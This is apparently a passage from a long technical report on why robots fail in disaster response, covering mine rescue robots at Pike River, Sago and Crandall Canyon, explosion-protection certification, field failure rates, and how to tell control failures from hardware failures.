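The 22-metre arm finally entered Unit 2 on 2 October 2026. Jin (2026) reports in *На аварийной «Фукусиме-1» в реактор запустили 22-метровую роботизированную «руку»* that it will spend several months cutting. Jiji Press reports that the whole operation, including collecting three-dimensional data for designing later equipment, will take about half a year. The arm's first targets include the rail that Scorpion could not cross. TEPCO expects to use the arm to collect several more grams of fuel in 2027. Kim reports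 that large-scale removal is planned to begin at Unit 3 in fiscal 2037, and that the government and TEPCO are considering AI-controlled robots for the work.

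## Why robots failed in mines and bomb disposal, and how often

Water, mud and snagged cables have stopped robots in coal mines, much as rubble and cables stopped them in reactors. A danger particular to coal mines is that the air may still hold enough methane after an explosion for a robot's motors and batteries to ignite it. Engineers know how to prevent this, but the protection makes a robot heavier, slower and more likely to get stranded.

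Rescue crews have used ground robots in mines more often than in any other kind of disaster. Robin Murphy, an American specialist in rescue robots, counted 28 disasters between 2001 and 2013 at which crews used robots or had them on site. Twelve were underground mine incidents, according to *Soma Turkey Mine Disasters* (2014), a post from Murphy's rescue-robotics centre, CRASAR. At four of the 28, crews had robots on site but could not use them, and three of those four were in mines.

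### Pike River

Methane exploded in New Zealand's Pike River coal mine on 19 November 2010 and trapped 29 men. Four days later, gas readings were still too high for rescuers to enter, so the mine company sent an army bomb-disposal robot up the 2.3 km access tunnel. The NZ Herald reported that the robot kept working through dripping water, dust and heat but broke down about 550 metres in, when it went under a large gush of water.

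Operators restarted the robot overnight. It got about 1,000 metres into the tunnel before its battery ran out, Price reported in *Pike search efforts still based on robots* for the trade outlet International Coal News. A second army robot had reached about 800 metres by then. The only noteworthy footage up to that point showed a cap lamp, still lit, belonging to one of the two miners who had walked out.

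The water was foreseeable because miners at Pike River cut the coal with high-pressure water jets, yet Price reported that the risk assessment had apparently not ensured that the robot was waterproof. The army had modified the robot for the conditions it expected, but the robot normally worked on explosive devices in the open air. AFP's *Scientists say robot was 'long shot' in NZealand mine rescue* (2010) quoted Murphy as calling it a long shot to use any robot in an environment it was not designed for.

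A more serious criticism was that the robots were not protected against igniting gas. Sean Dessureault, a mining engineer at the University of Arizona, told AFP that heat, tiny sparks or static electricity from a robot could cause another explosion. Rescuers still hoped to find the 29 men alive, so an unprotected robot put the people it was meant to help at risk. The mine exploded again at 2.37 pm on 24 November, according to the timeline in RNZ's *Robots in the Pike River Mine*, which gives no cause. Two robots were in the tunnel, but their presence is not evidence that they set off the explosion.

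In March 2011, when the air in the mine held too little oxygen to sustain a fire, the mine's receivers sent in a larger, 1,200 kg vehicle from Western Australia's Water Corporation. It was normally used to inspect water tunnels and could get wet. Price's *Roof fall investigations at Pike River* reports that it drove about 1,600 metres to an abandoned loader, then got stuck in a ditch while reversing away. It carried a smaller robot for getting around obstacles, but that did not work either.

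New Zealand Police's *Police release full footage of robot which entered Pike River Mine* (2017) counts this as the fourth robot entry. No robot came out under its own power. Recovery crews found four in 2020 at 532, 759, 944 and 953 metres, according to Scoop's *Further Robots Recovered*, and the small robot at 1,566 metres, according to AMSJ's *Pike River Mine*. The large vehicle was at 953 metres, more than 600 metres back from the loader. Either its operators freed it from the ditch and lost it again on the way out, or one of the reported distances is wrong.

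### The V2 at Sago

Under American mining law, equipment is "permissible" if the federal regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), has approved it for use in gassy mines. MSHA approved its own rescue robot, the V2, in February 2004. The V2 was still the only permissible robot in the United States 14 years later, according to *Robotics Technology in Mine Disaster Reconnaissance, Rescue and Recovery* (Trevits, Patts and Luxbacher, 2018).

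The V2 mine-rescue robot started as a bomb-disposal robot. Its maker added explosion-proof motors, gas sensors and a fibre-optic cable, and MSHA paid $265,000 for the robot, according to MSHA's *Mine Rescue Robot*. With the safety equipment, it weighs over 1,200 pounds (about 540 kg) and stands 1.27 metres tall, so it cannot enter collapsed areas or places with low roofs. The cable can snag on debris when the robot turns, or fall under its tracks and break. Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues point out in *Search and Rescue Robotics* that a bomb squad can tolerate a slow and heavy robot, but mine rescuers are trying to reach people before they suffocate.

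On 2 January 2006 an explosion at the Sago mine in West Virginia trapped 13 miners, 12 of whom died. The air coming out of the mine contained 1.5% methane and enough carbon monoxide to suggest a fire. Rescue teams had to wait outside until repeated readings showed that nothing was burning, so this was the kind of emergency the V2 was meant for.

The robot was in a repair shop in Tennessee. MSHA's *Sago Mine Rescue Effort* records that the agency stopped the repairs and rushed it to the mine, where it had trouble moving and gathering information about the air. Staff soon set it aside. Reports differ on what stopped it. Associated Press' *Mine robot bogged down in mud in West Virginia rescue* (2006) attributes the failure to mud, while Murphy and colleagues write that the robot got stuck on rails about 700 metres in. It may have run into both. Neither account attributes the failure to the cable,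 which had been damaged in earlier tests.

Even a faultless V2 could not have reached the miners from outside, because they were about 3 km from the surface. MSHA gives the robot's range as 5,000 feet (1.5 km), and Trevits and colleagues give 3,500 feet (1.1 km). Operators would have had to drive it from a base underground, but the gas prevented this in the first hours.

Having only one approved robot was a weakness. If a robot spends a tenth of its time in repair, a rescue service that owns one will be without it in one emergency in ten, not counting faults that appear on the day. A second robot would cut that to one in a hundred if the two broke down independently, but an identical robot would get stuck on the same rails as the first.

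### A robot down a borehole

In August 2007, part of the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah collapsed on six miners. Rescuers drilled seven boreholes from the mountain above, each taking at least 40 hours. The widest was nearly nine inches (23 cm) across, and the rescuers had no robot that would fit. Two companies built one on short notice, with tracks from one company and control electronics from the other, according to Scientific American's *Robot-Assisted Rescuers Seek Answers in Wake of Utah Mine Collapse*.

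The crew lowered this robot through the fourth hole to the floor of the mine, about 1,500 feet (460 metres) down, where it travelled seven feet (2 metres). Its cameras showed rocks, mud and wire mesh that had fallen from the roof. The crew left it in the hole overnight, and by morning the rock had shifted. When they tried to pull the robot out, it jammed 52 feet below the surface. They tried to break up the blockage with a 400-pound chisel, but the robot is still there.

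The robot barely fitted the hole, so a slight movement of the rock was enough to trap it. One of its builders told Scientific American that he would use a smaller version next time. A smaller robot would have had more clearance, but it might have been even worse at crossing the rubble at the bottom. Two more boreholes collapsed before the crew could use them, and no change to the robot could have prevented that.

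### What tests found in two newer robots

After Sago, Congress directed the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) to develop better mine rescue equipment. NIOSH paid for two robots to explore ahead of rescue teams. The Gemini-Scout, from Sandia National Laboratories, was a fast vehicle on tracks, meant to enter through the mine's opening. The Snake, from Sarcos, was a 12 kg jointed robot, 4 inches (10 cm) across, that crews could lower down a borehole.

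Both robots did much of what their designers intended. Trevits and colleagues report that the Gemini-Scout crossed piles of debris and water 18 inches deep. Its operators, steering only by its cameras, drove it by fibre-optic cable to more than 2,600 feet (800 metres) from their console. By radio, they reached about 500 feet in a working coal mine and 1,100 feet in a flatter test mine. The Snake went down a borehole, climbed steep slopes and righted itself after falling over.

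MSHA's emergency team then field-tested each robot for 30 days. The team found that the Gemini-Scout's batteries were too heavy, its track motors were unreliable, and its cable reel was too fragile for a mine. The Snake had a fault in its middle section as it moved from the vertical hole to the mine floor, and its fibre-optic cable broke at the connector where it entered the body. These are ordinary faults for prototypes, and engineers can fix most of them. Earlier testing had already led to one round of repairs, and these faults were found only because the people who would use the robots in an emergency drove them for a month.

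Neither robot was permissible. NIOSH's engineers had designed many parts with approval in mind, but Trevits and colleagues conclude that full protection would take away much of the speed or small size that made the robots useful. The robots were also unlikely to sell, because so few organisations need a mine rescue robot. In 2018 NIOSH was still deciding what to do with them.

### How explosion protection works

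Methane burns in air at concentrations between about 5% and 15%, because there is too little fuel below that range and too little oxygen above it. Gas above the range is still dangerous because it becomes explosive wherever fresh air dilutes it enough.

Very little energy is needed to start the fire. At the most easily ignited concentration, a spark of about 0.3 millijoules will do it. The energy stored in a capacitor, a component found in nearly every electronic circuit, is

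E = ½CV²

where C is its capacitance and V the voltage. A 100-microfarad capacitor charged to 24 volts holds about 29 millijoules, roughly a hundred times as much. Besides the sparks, heat and static described in Section 1, metal scraping on rock can ignite gas. Designers have three main methods of dealing with the electrical sources.

A **flameproof enclosure** is a strong metal box around parts that spark or get hot. Gas can seep in and ignite, but the box withstands the explosion, and the burning gas cools as it escapes through long, narrow gaps at the joints, so it can't ignite the gas outside. AEMT's *Hazardous Area Ex Concepts* (2018) describes this method as containing the explosion and quenching the flame. How narrow the gaps must be depends on the gas. In tests, methane flames die out in gaps of up to about 1.1 mm, but hydrogen flames only in gaps below about 0.3 mm. Partly for this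 reason, *Organisational Measures*, from Ireland's workplace safety regulator, the HSA, puts the two gases in different groups. Flameproof enclosures make a robot heavier, because the walls and bolts have to withstand an explosion. Damage to a joint can also ruin the protection without affecting how the robot drives.

**Intrinsic safety** limits the electrical energy in a circuit so that even a short circuit or a broken wire cannot make a spark strong enough to ignite the gas. It needs no heavy box and suits sensors and signal wires, but it usually allows a circuit only a few watts, which is too little to drive a whole robot. ANYbotics' *ANYmal X Technical Specifications*, from August 2022, lists a 932 watt-hour battery that lasts one to two hours, so the robot draws between about 470 and 930 watts on average.

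In a **pressurised housing**, clean air or an inert gas keeps the pressure slightly higher than outside, so flammable gas cannot leak in and ordinary electronics can run inside. ANYmal X has a main body filled with nitrogen. If the pressure drops, the electronics lose their protection and may have to switch off, so a leaking seal can end a mission even though every motor and computer still works. ANYbotics says the site must also supply nitrogen at least 99.9% pure, and staff must refill the robot outside the hazardous area.

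Sealed boxes and pressurised housings both limit a robot's computing power, because a fan cannot draw in outside air to cool the processors. The heat has to escape through the walls, which must stay below the ignition temperature of the gas. Certifiers assign equipment a temperature class based on how hot its surface can get, including under fault conditions. ANYmal X is in class T4, which means its surface gets no hotter than 135°C. Its 2022 specification lists two six-core processors. Adding a more powerful one, for example to run a larger neural network, would change the certified design, so the certifier would need to assess it again.

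Most robots need several methods of explosion protection at once. ANYmal X's 2022 marking is "Ex db eb ib op is pxb sb IIB T4 Gb". In this marking, "db" stands for a flameproof enclosure, "eb" for extra precautions against sparks and overheating in parts that normally produce neither, and "ib" for intrinsic safety. "op is" stands for light beams too weak to ignite gas, "pxb" for pressurisation, and "sb" for special solutions outside the standard methods. IIB is the gas group and Gb the level of protection. Bureau Veritas (2023), which certified the robot, calls the certification process complex because it involves so many methods.

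In British plants, the hazard zone determines which category of equipment employers may install, according to HSE's *Hazardous Area Classification and Control of Ignition Sources*. This works when engineers know where gas can leak and how well the ventilation clears it. An explosion in a mine can wreck the ventilation, so zones mapped beforehand may no longer apply.

### Why a methane cut-off strands the robot

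European rules divide mining equipment into two categories. M1 equipment must remain safe in an explosive atmosphere even after rare faults, so it can keep running there. It generally needs two independent forms of protection. M2 equipment must switch off when the air becomes explosive. A robot protected only by a flameproof box falls into M2, which limits its use for exploring mines filled with explosive gas.

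NIOSH had this problem with the Gemini-Scout. The robot was not permissible, so its live circuits could have ignited methane. Sandia changed the robot's software to power it down when it detected a high methane concentration. This removes the most likely sources of a spark before the gas reaches the explosive range, which protects the mine and any survivors in it.

Once shut down, the robot cannot drive out. Its cameras and gas sensors are off too, so the people outside stop learning about conditions just as they become dangerous. They could wait for the gas to clear, but with the fans down that may take days or weeks. They could restart the robot remotely only if a circuit stayed live to receive the command, and that circuit would need protection against igniting gas. Meanwhile, the robot may be blocking a narrow tunnel.

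Such a cut-off can stop a robot well before the gas around it can explode. American coal mines must ordinarily switch off electrical equipment in a working area when methane reaches 1%, and methane can explode at 5%. The air leaving Sago contained 1.5% methane, so a robot with its cut-off set at 1% would have shut down at the entrance. Setting the limit closer to 5% would let a robot travel further, but would leave less time to react if it drove into a pocket of gas, and less margin for sensor error.

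A robot that relies on a cut-off also depends on an accurate gas sensor for its safety. One common type of methane sensor burns a little of the gas, so it reads too low when oxygen is scarce. At Pike River, the first borehole sample was very high in methane and fairly low in oxygen. At Sago, the V2 had trouble sampling the air, which left rescuers with less information, but the robot's protection did not depend on those readings. The same fault in the Gemini-Scout could have left it running in explosive gas.

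Designers can reduce the trade-off by having the robot turn back at one gas concentration and cut its power only at a higher one. This helps if the concentration rises gradually along the route, but not if gas builds up behind the robot.

### Robots certified for gas today

Oil and chemical companies can now buy several kinds of inspection robot for explosive atmospheres. RoboticsTomorrow's *Explosion-Proof Robotics in ATEX/IECEx Environments* (2025) describes four-legged robots for stairs and gratings, tracked robots for routine patrols, and arms for handling samples. It lists cost as one reason companies still use them selectively.

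The tracked robots have a simple layout and weigh a fraction of what the V2 does. ExRobotics' *Technical Specifications EXRobot* (2020) lists a weight of 75 to 100 kg, a speed of 0.8 metres a second, up to two hours of driving and Zone 1 certification. A later model, the ExR-2, has fully enclosed electronics and a drive chain that does not spark, according to PCNE's *ATEX certified autonomous robot for plant inspections*. However, these robots patrol maintained industrial sites, and they are certified for use around industrial gases, not approved for coal mines.

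ANYmal X weighs 60 kg and needed purpose-built batteries, motors and ventilation, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation. A buyer should read the robot's current certificate, because sources differ on which certifications it has. Explosion-protected equipment can have a European certificate, called ATEX, and an international one, called IECEx. The 2022 specification lists both, Bureau Veritas referred in 2023 to an IECEx certification, and Industry EMEA's *Robot management software integrates explosion proof quadrupeds* describes the robot as certified under both. But ANYbotics' current page lists only the ATEX certificate. The company explains that IECEx requires an audit of the production line, which begins after launch, and that this certificate will come with the first production robots.

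The robot's other specifications have also changed. The 2022 version ran for 60 to 120 minutes on a charge and was fully protected against temporary immersion in water. The current one runs for more than three hours but is rated only against water jets, a reduction in protection that would have mattered at Pike River. The company lists light and moderate rain among the conditions it can handle.

Mines with little methane are easier for robots. *Automated mining inspection against the odds* (Robohub, 2022) describes how a team sent ten robots into one of the largest underground limestone mines in the United States, with MSHA's backing. Limestone seldom releases much gas, so the team could choose robots for their mobility and cameras. They set up a wireless network that extended 1.7 km underground, which avoided the trailing cable that limited the V2. The robots recorded video and laser scans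 for a three-dimensional model of the mine.

### How often robots failed

The accidents above show how robots fail, but not how often, because people write more about failures than about uneventful trips. To calculate a failure rate, someone has to log every failure and every hour of use. Murphy and her student Jennifer Carlson did this in the early 2000s, mostly for small, remote-controlled ground robots.

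Carlson and Murphy (2003), in *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, followed 13 robots of seven models from three manufacturers over two years. The robots averaged 8 hours of use between failures and were available less than half the time. Among robots used outdoors and in other field conditions, 42% of failures began in the platform (the vehicle itself) and 29% in the control system.

A year later, *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) extended the records to 15 robots and three years. It found better figures, with an average of 24 hours between failures and an availability of 54%. The control system was now the most common source of failures, at 32%, ahead of the mechanical platform. With so few robots, a change in which ones broke, or in what people used them for, could reverse that order, so it is not evidence that control had got worse.

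The availability figures also imply long repairs. A robot that runs 24 hours between failures and is available 54% of the time is out of service for about 20 hours after each failure. In the 2003 study, availability was below 50%, so the average repair took longer than the average 8 hours of use between failures.

Military robots were no more reliable. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies covering 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle. Eight were field tests run from the US Army's Fort Leonard Wood, one was the two-year study, and one covered the search of the World Trade Center ruins in 2001. The robots averaged 6 to 20 hours between failures. In one of the army tests, robots failed 35 times in 32 days. The main cause varied between studies. In one, half the failures were in the effectors, the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings,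 while in another 54% were in the control system.

These figures are the closest to bomb disposal, but they cover military and rescue work in general. A bomb squad might use its robot for an hour at a time on a paved street, which is easier on the machine than a day in rubble. But if the robot fails beside a suspected bomb, a technician may have to walk up to the bomb.

In one of the studies Carlson (2004) drew on in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, 94% of failures halted the robot's task until someone repaired it. In two other studies, people could make the repair in the field in about two-thirds of cases. Nobody can reach a robot in a gas-filled mine, so even a loose connector that takes five minutes to fix can end the mission.

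An average failure rate can be a poor guide to how a robot will perform in particular conditions. In January 2005 Murphy's team took a small tracked robot to a mudslide at La Conchita, California. Murphy and colleagues report that it failed two minutes into its first run, when a root pulled off one of its tracks, and four minutes into its second, when a track came off on thick carpet. Later that year, after Hurricane Katrina, the same model searched a flat in Mississippi without trouble on a smooth linoleum floor. The robot's tracks came from a design for smooth ventilation ducts, and neither the maker nor the rescue team had tested it in realistic conditions.

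### The chance of finishing a mission

The formula in Section 1 for the chance of finishing a job assumes that failures arrive at a constant rate. To see where it comes from, suppose the mean time between failures is M hours and the mission lasts t hours. Divide the mission into n short, equal intervals. The chance of a failure in each one is about t/(nM), so the chance of getting through all of them is

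(1 − t/(nM))ⁿ

As the intervals get shorter and n grows, this approaches e^(−t/M). With a mean of 8 hours, a 2-hour mission succeeds with probability e^(−0.25), or 78%, and a 10-hour mission with probability e^(−1.25), or 29%. The table applies the formula to the averages from the field studies.

| Mean time between failures | 2-hour mission | 10-hour mission |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 72% | 19% |
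| 8 hours | 78% | 29% |
| 20 hours | 90% | 61% |
| 24 hours | 92% | 66% |

A buyer can also calculate the mean time between failures that a mission requires. For a 95% chance of completing a 10-hour mission without a failure, it has to be about 195 hours, eight times the best average in the table.

The constant rate is a strong assumption, because it means that a robot is no more likely to fail in its tenth hour than in its first, whatever has happened to it in between. Real robots often fail early, because of a bad connection or an assembly mistake, or late, as parts wear out. The rate also changes with the surroundings, so a steady 8-hour average did not describe the first Pike River robot's risk of failure when it reached the gush of water.

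Even if each robot had a constant failure rate, a fleet average could be misleading. Suppose half the robots in a store average 2 hours between failures and the other half average 14. The overall average is 8 hours, which implies a 78% chance of finishing a 2-hour mission, but a robot picked at random has only a 62% chance. Carlson and colleagues found that the times between failures in their records varied widely, and warned that their averages were not reliable predictors of future failures. The table is therefore more useful for deciding whether a mission needs a spare robot or a way to retrieve the first one than for predicting how a particular robot will perform.

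The studies are also more than 20 years old. Robots have changed a great deal since, so the studies do not show how often a modern bomb-disposal robot or a walking robot fails. Published product information may not help much either. ANYbotics reports that its customers analyse more than 120,000 inspections a month, and gives ANYmal X's battery life, temperature limits and maximum stair height, but no failure rate. The inspection count is not enough to calculate one. A buyer would also need the manufacturer to provide the number of failures, the hours of operation, the robots' operating conditions and its definition of a failure.

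## Telling control failures from hardware failures

A failure rate measures how often robots break down, but not whether a better controller would have prevented the breakdowns. To find out, an investigator has to ask whether the robot, in its physical condition at the time, could have finished the job with the right commands. If so, control failed; otherwise, the fault lay in the hardware, the site or the preparation.

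### How a programmed controller breaks down

A program for moving waste cans from a tray to a drum might send a robot arm's gripper to a stored position, close it, lift the can, move it across and release it. The engineer who wrote it would be assuming that the can is in the expected place, that the gripper will hold it firmly, that the sensors work, and that the list of things that could go wrong is complete.

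If someone knocks the tray, the gripper closes beside the can. If the can is greasy, it slips out, and the arm carries nothing to the drum. If radiation speckles the camera image, the program may calculate the wrong position. If the can has burst and the engineer never thought to program a response, the arm either stops or carries on as if the can were whole.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *VABAR* that fixed programs are often fast and reliable in highly structured surroundings, but people have to retune them when conditions change.

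A program can check its own work, but it also needs a way to recover when a check fails. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, had AI coding models write and repair programs for simulated robot arms. In one run, the hand stopped 109 mm short of a wrench. The program detected this and raised an error, because closing the gripper there would have caught whatever was beside the wrench. This prevented a bad grasp, but the program had no other way to reach the wrench, so the attempt ended.

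Many failures in the study triggered no check. Among the finished programs, 49% of failures were misplacements, which left the object in the wrong position, and most of these produced no error message. In a glovebox, a silent failure can be worse than a stop because the next step begins with a container in the wrong place.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues used programs written by people, which succeeded 82% of the time. They always succeeded at meshing gears, but only 47% of the time at routing a flexible cable. This is probably because a cable, unlike a gear, bends when the gripper touches it, so its measured position soon goes out of date.

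### Ten grasps in a row

A small position error can ruin a long job. Suppose a gripper can pick up an object as long as the object is within 5 mm of where the program expects it, on either side. The error in the expected position follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with standard deviation σ. The chance of a successful grasp is

P = 2Φ(5/σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its centre. If σ is 4 mm, the tolerance is 1.25 standard deviations, and P = 2 × 0.894 − 1, or 79%. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten good grasps in a row is 0.79 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 9%.

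Now suppose a camera on the wrist measures the object again just before the gripper closes, which cuts σ to 1.5 mm. A single grasp now succeeds 99.9% of the time, and ten in a row succeed about 99% of the time. The improvement came from feedback, which means measuring the situation during the task and correcting for it. An engineer could write this correction in a few lines of code, without any machine learning.

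The table compares this with other changes to the same gripper.

| Change | One grasp | Ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 9% |
| Detect a miss, measure again and retry once | 96% | 63% |
| Fit a gripper that tolerates ±10 mm | 99% | 88% |
| Measure again before closing (σ = 1.5 mm) | 99.9% | 99% |
| Measure again, but with a camera mounted 4 mm off | 75% | 5% |

The retry helps only if the program can detect a miss and the miss does no harm, such as knocking the object over. In the last row, a precise camera that is consistently wrong by 4 mm gives worse results than the original rough estimate.

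One remedy is to measure the gripper and the object together and steer by the difference between them, so that an error affecting both cancels out. *Active Observation for Robust Visual Servoing in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested a system that steers this way. Without that feature, the error when the gripper closed rose from 6.6 to 14.5 mm. The system also looked for a clearer view when something blocked its camera, and switching that off cut its success rate from 94% to 72%.

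Real objects can also be tilted or awkwardly shaped. *Robotic Task Success Evaluation Under Multi-modal Non-Parametric Object Pose Uncertainty* (2024) extends the calculation to such cases by simulating which errors a grasp can tolerate, then working out how much of the expected error falls within that range. In *Is Image-based Object Pose Estimation Ready to Support Grasping?*, Joyce, Zhao and colleagues (2025) simulated grasps of 15 objects using positions estimated from a single image, with no feedback afterwards. Grasps generally succeeded more often when the errors were smaller, though less consistently for complicated shapes. A flexible hand did better than a rigid two-fingered gripper on simple boxes, cans and bottles, so flexibility can make up for some of the error.

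### How remote operation fails

A person can respond to events that no programmer anticipated, which is a strong reason to keep a human operator in control. But the operator sees the site only through cameras and acts on it only through a cable or radio link.

Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues (2022), in *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response*, describe how hard this is for beginners. They took part in a five-day exercise with KHG, the emergency organisation of Germany's nuclear industry, whose robots are all remotely operated. In one mission, the operator had to pull open a door with a wire loop while reversing the robot, drive up a ramp, pick up an object the size of an AA battery and put it in a shielded container. Three trainees took about 65 minutes on average, and two of them needed guidance from a colleague standing near the robot, which would be impossible in a real accident.

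The trainees also made many unnecessary movements, which the researchers took as a sign of growing fatigue. They attributed the difficulty mainly to narrow camera views, changing picture quality and the effort of controlling an arm while working out where it was. *SUBTA* (2026), a paper on remotely operated assembly, also links fatigue and errors to the need to command every movement continuously.

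**Camera views.** KHG always sends a second robot to film the first from outside. A camera that the operator can move also helps. In tests described in *ViewVR* (2025), operators completed 78% of tasks with a movable head camera and 63% with a fixed one, although the movable camera gave some of them motion sickness. A robot with several sensors can still have blind spots. One robot described in *ASAP-MO* (2025) combined camera readings with a laser scan parallel to the floor, but close to a radiation source on the ground, the two views no longer overlapped and the system missed the source.

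**Delay.** *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* (2023) reports interviews with 13 expert operators, including four from nuclear maintenance and three from bomb disposal. The bomb-disposal operators noticed no delay over fibre-optic cable but delays of up to 1 to 2 seconds by radio. An arm moving at 5 cm a second travels 10 cm in 2 seconds, which is twenty times the tolerance of the gripper in the example above.

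One operator described opening a car door with the gripper. As the door swings, the grip can slip, and the operator has less than a second to correct it. With a radio delay, the gripper may have slipped off before the operator sees it move. This operator solved the problem by taping a crowbar to the robot and hooking the door open.

Nuclear operators in the same study were happy to let pre-programmed movements bring the arm close to its target, but wanted full control once it touched anything. One gave the example of starting a nut on a thread, where the operator has to feel whether the nut has gone on crooked. Operators could also make mistakes at this stage, such as losing track of which way was down after rotating a camera view. If they then braced the arm in the wrong direction, they had under a second to stop it falling into something.

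A cable can snag, as Quince's did, while a radio signal can lag or drop out. An operator therefore has to choose the link less likely to have problems at the site, and decide beforehand what the robot should do if it fails.

Operators can lose track of the arm's shape. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) lists excessive force, collisions between parts of the robot and joints reaching their limits among the ways that remote bolting can fail. Software limited the force and stopped the arm at its joint limits, but the operator had to watch a screen to keep parts of the robot from colliding, and one attempt failed because they did collide. Because the software safeguards are programmed controls, a remotely operated robot can benefit from better software while a person still operates it.

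### The 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest for disaster robots that combined remote operation with programmed control. In the 2015 finals, 23 teams had an hour to complete eight tasks with robots that carried their own power, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*. The tasks included driving a car, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. According to The Robot Report, DARPA deliberately made the communications slow and intermittent, and three teams completed every task.

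In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues asked the teams what had caused their robots' falls and other failures. The teams reported on themselves voluntarily, and the researchers had also competed, so the answers are better for identifying kinds of failure than for counting them.

People and software shared control of every robot. An operator typically marked a target, such as a valve, in a camera image, and software planned the steps and kept the robot balanced. Failures came from both the operators and the software.

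All of the top six teams made major operator errors, which led to falls, long delays, failed tasks or resets, in which people had to handle the robot. Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that robots fell because they moved too fast. Instead, the time limit led operators to hurry and make mistakes.

Three of the teams had software errors that they hadn't found despite extensive testing in simulation and on replicas of the course. One of these errors helped cause a fall on the stairs. Programmed behaviours also failed after small changes. A drill bit slightly longer than the one used in practice caused trouble for the winning team, KAIST. Another team's robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 cm and fell.

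Hardware also failed on Atlas, the Boston Dynamics humanoid used by Atkeson's team, WPI-CMU. Something on the robot broke every few hours or, at best, every few days. The forearms were so unreliable that both rarely worked at once, yet the team had chosen a two-handed method for the drilling task, a choice it later called a big mistake. Depending on two working forearms was a planning failure, separate from the hardware failure of the forearm itself.

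WPI-CMU also lost its link to the robot for at least six minutes in front of the stairs, where DARPA had promised full communications. The team could easily have programmed the robot to act on its own if the link dropped, but had not expected to need this.

Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *No Falls, No Resets*, explain how a fairly simple piece of feedback stopped their robot from falling twice. The software continuously estimated where the robot's weight was heading, using a quantity called the corrected capture point:

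corrected capture point = c + v√(z/g) + Δ

Here c is the point on the ground below the robot's centre of mass, v is the centre of mass's horizontal velocity, z is its height, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and Δ is the shift caused by an outside force. For a 150 kg robot with its centre of mass 1 metre up, a steady push of 60 newtons, about the weight of a 6 kg object, shifts the calculated point by roughly 4 cm. If that point came too close to the edge of the area covered by the robot's feet, the software froze the arms but kept the robot balancing.

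During the second run, the right forearm broke as the robot began to cut the wall. The broken forearm wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The software froze the movement, and the operator recovered the robot. This kept the hardware failure from ending the run, although better control could not have repaired the forearm or saved the drilling task.

Another team, IHMC, used a system that beeped when its robot's balance point was about 2 cm off and automatically stopped the arms at 4 cm, so operators no longer had to check every movement as carefully for collisions. Neither system used learning. Walking robots have improved since the contest, but it remains one of the few cases in which competing teams publicly explained their failures.

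### Sorting the nuclear and mining cases

The table applies the test at the start of this section to the incidents in damaged reactors and mines.

| Case | Cause | Method of control | Could better control have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl robots, 1986 | Radiation, moisture and rubble | Remote | Partly |
| Japan's emergency robots, 2011 | No robots or crews kept ready | None in place | No |
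| Quince, 2011 | Snagged cable | Remote | Yes |
| Unit 2 cleaning robot, 2017 | Cameras went dark, cause unknown | Remote | No |
| Scorpion, 2017 | Jammed track on a dirty rail | Remote | Partly |
| Fuel sampler, August 2024 | Pipes put in the wrong order | Remote | No |
| Fuel sampler, September 2024 | Two cameras lost, possibly through radiation | Remote | No |
| V2 at Sago, 2006 | Mud, rails or both | Remote | Partly |
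| Crandall Canyon robot, 2007 | Rock shifted in the borehole | Remote | No |
| First Pike River robot, 2010 | Water | Remote | No |
| The same robot, restarted | Battery ran out | Remote | Partly |
| Large vehicle at Pike River, 2011 | Stuck in a ditch while reversing | Remote | Yes |

Every entry in the last column is a judgement, because nobody has repeated these missions with a different controller. Some of the causes are also uncertain. For example, if spray or dirt covered the cleaning robot's lenses, a different way of driving might have helped. The claim that water caused the failure at Pike River comes from press reports, and *Pike River Mine robots fails* (2010), posted at the time by Murphy's centre, CRASAR, gives no cause.

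Quince is the clearest example of a control failure, because its successors continued working with automatic cable winders. The large vehicle at Pike River had presumably driven past the ditch on its way in, so software that retraced its recorded route might have kept it out of the ditch. *ASAP-MO* recommends this function for returning a robot to its starting point.

The "partly" entries are harder to settle. Gentler driving might have taken Scorpion further, or the deposits might have stopped any tracked robot. A programmed limit could have turned the Pike River robot back while it still had enough charge to return, but rescuers looking for 29 men may have preferred to see further into the tunnel. At Chernobyl, better control could have helped robots move through the rubble but not withstand the radiation.

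No controller can raise the dose that a camera withstands, waterproof a robot or train a crew before an accident, so a buyer has to deal with these through testing, sealing and practice. Control software can at most reduce a robot's exposure to radiation. Chiou and colleagues mention navigation software that uses radiation readings to plan safer routes, which would help a robot in a large building more than one on a single rail.

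Better control could prevent snagged cables, poor footing and failed grasps, because these failures depend on how the robot moves. However, the fix does not have to be a learned controller. A cable winder dealt with Quince's cable problem, and a crowbar dealt with the car door. Before paying for a learned controller, a buyer should find out whether feedback, a programmed limit or a hardware change would prevent the same failure.

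### Checking the sorting against other records

Twelve incidents are a small sample, and researchers who have studied more failures classify them differently. Carlson sorted 44 field failures into physical failures, which begin inside the robot, and human failures. That scheme counts the control system as a physical source, along with parts such as the effectors. The "control system" percentages in Section 3 may therefore include dead electronics as well as bad commands, so they do not show how many failures a better controller would have prevented. Among the human failures, slips (carrying out the right intention wrongly) were more common than mistakes in the plan itself. Warnings and automatic limits can catch many slips.

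To locate a failure, Xie and colleagues ask whether the robot perceived the scene correctly, chose a suitable action, carried it out physically and noticed the result. *RoboFAC* (2025) similarly separates errors in planning the task, planning the movement and executing it. These schemes break a "yes" or "partly" into specific problems that an engineer can work on. For instance, Scorpion's jam was a failure of physical execution, so better cameras alone would probably not have freed the robot.

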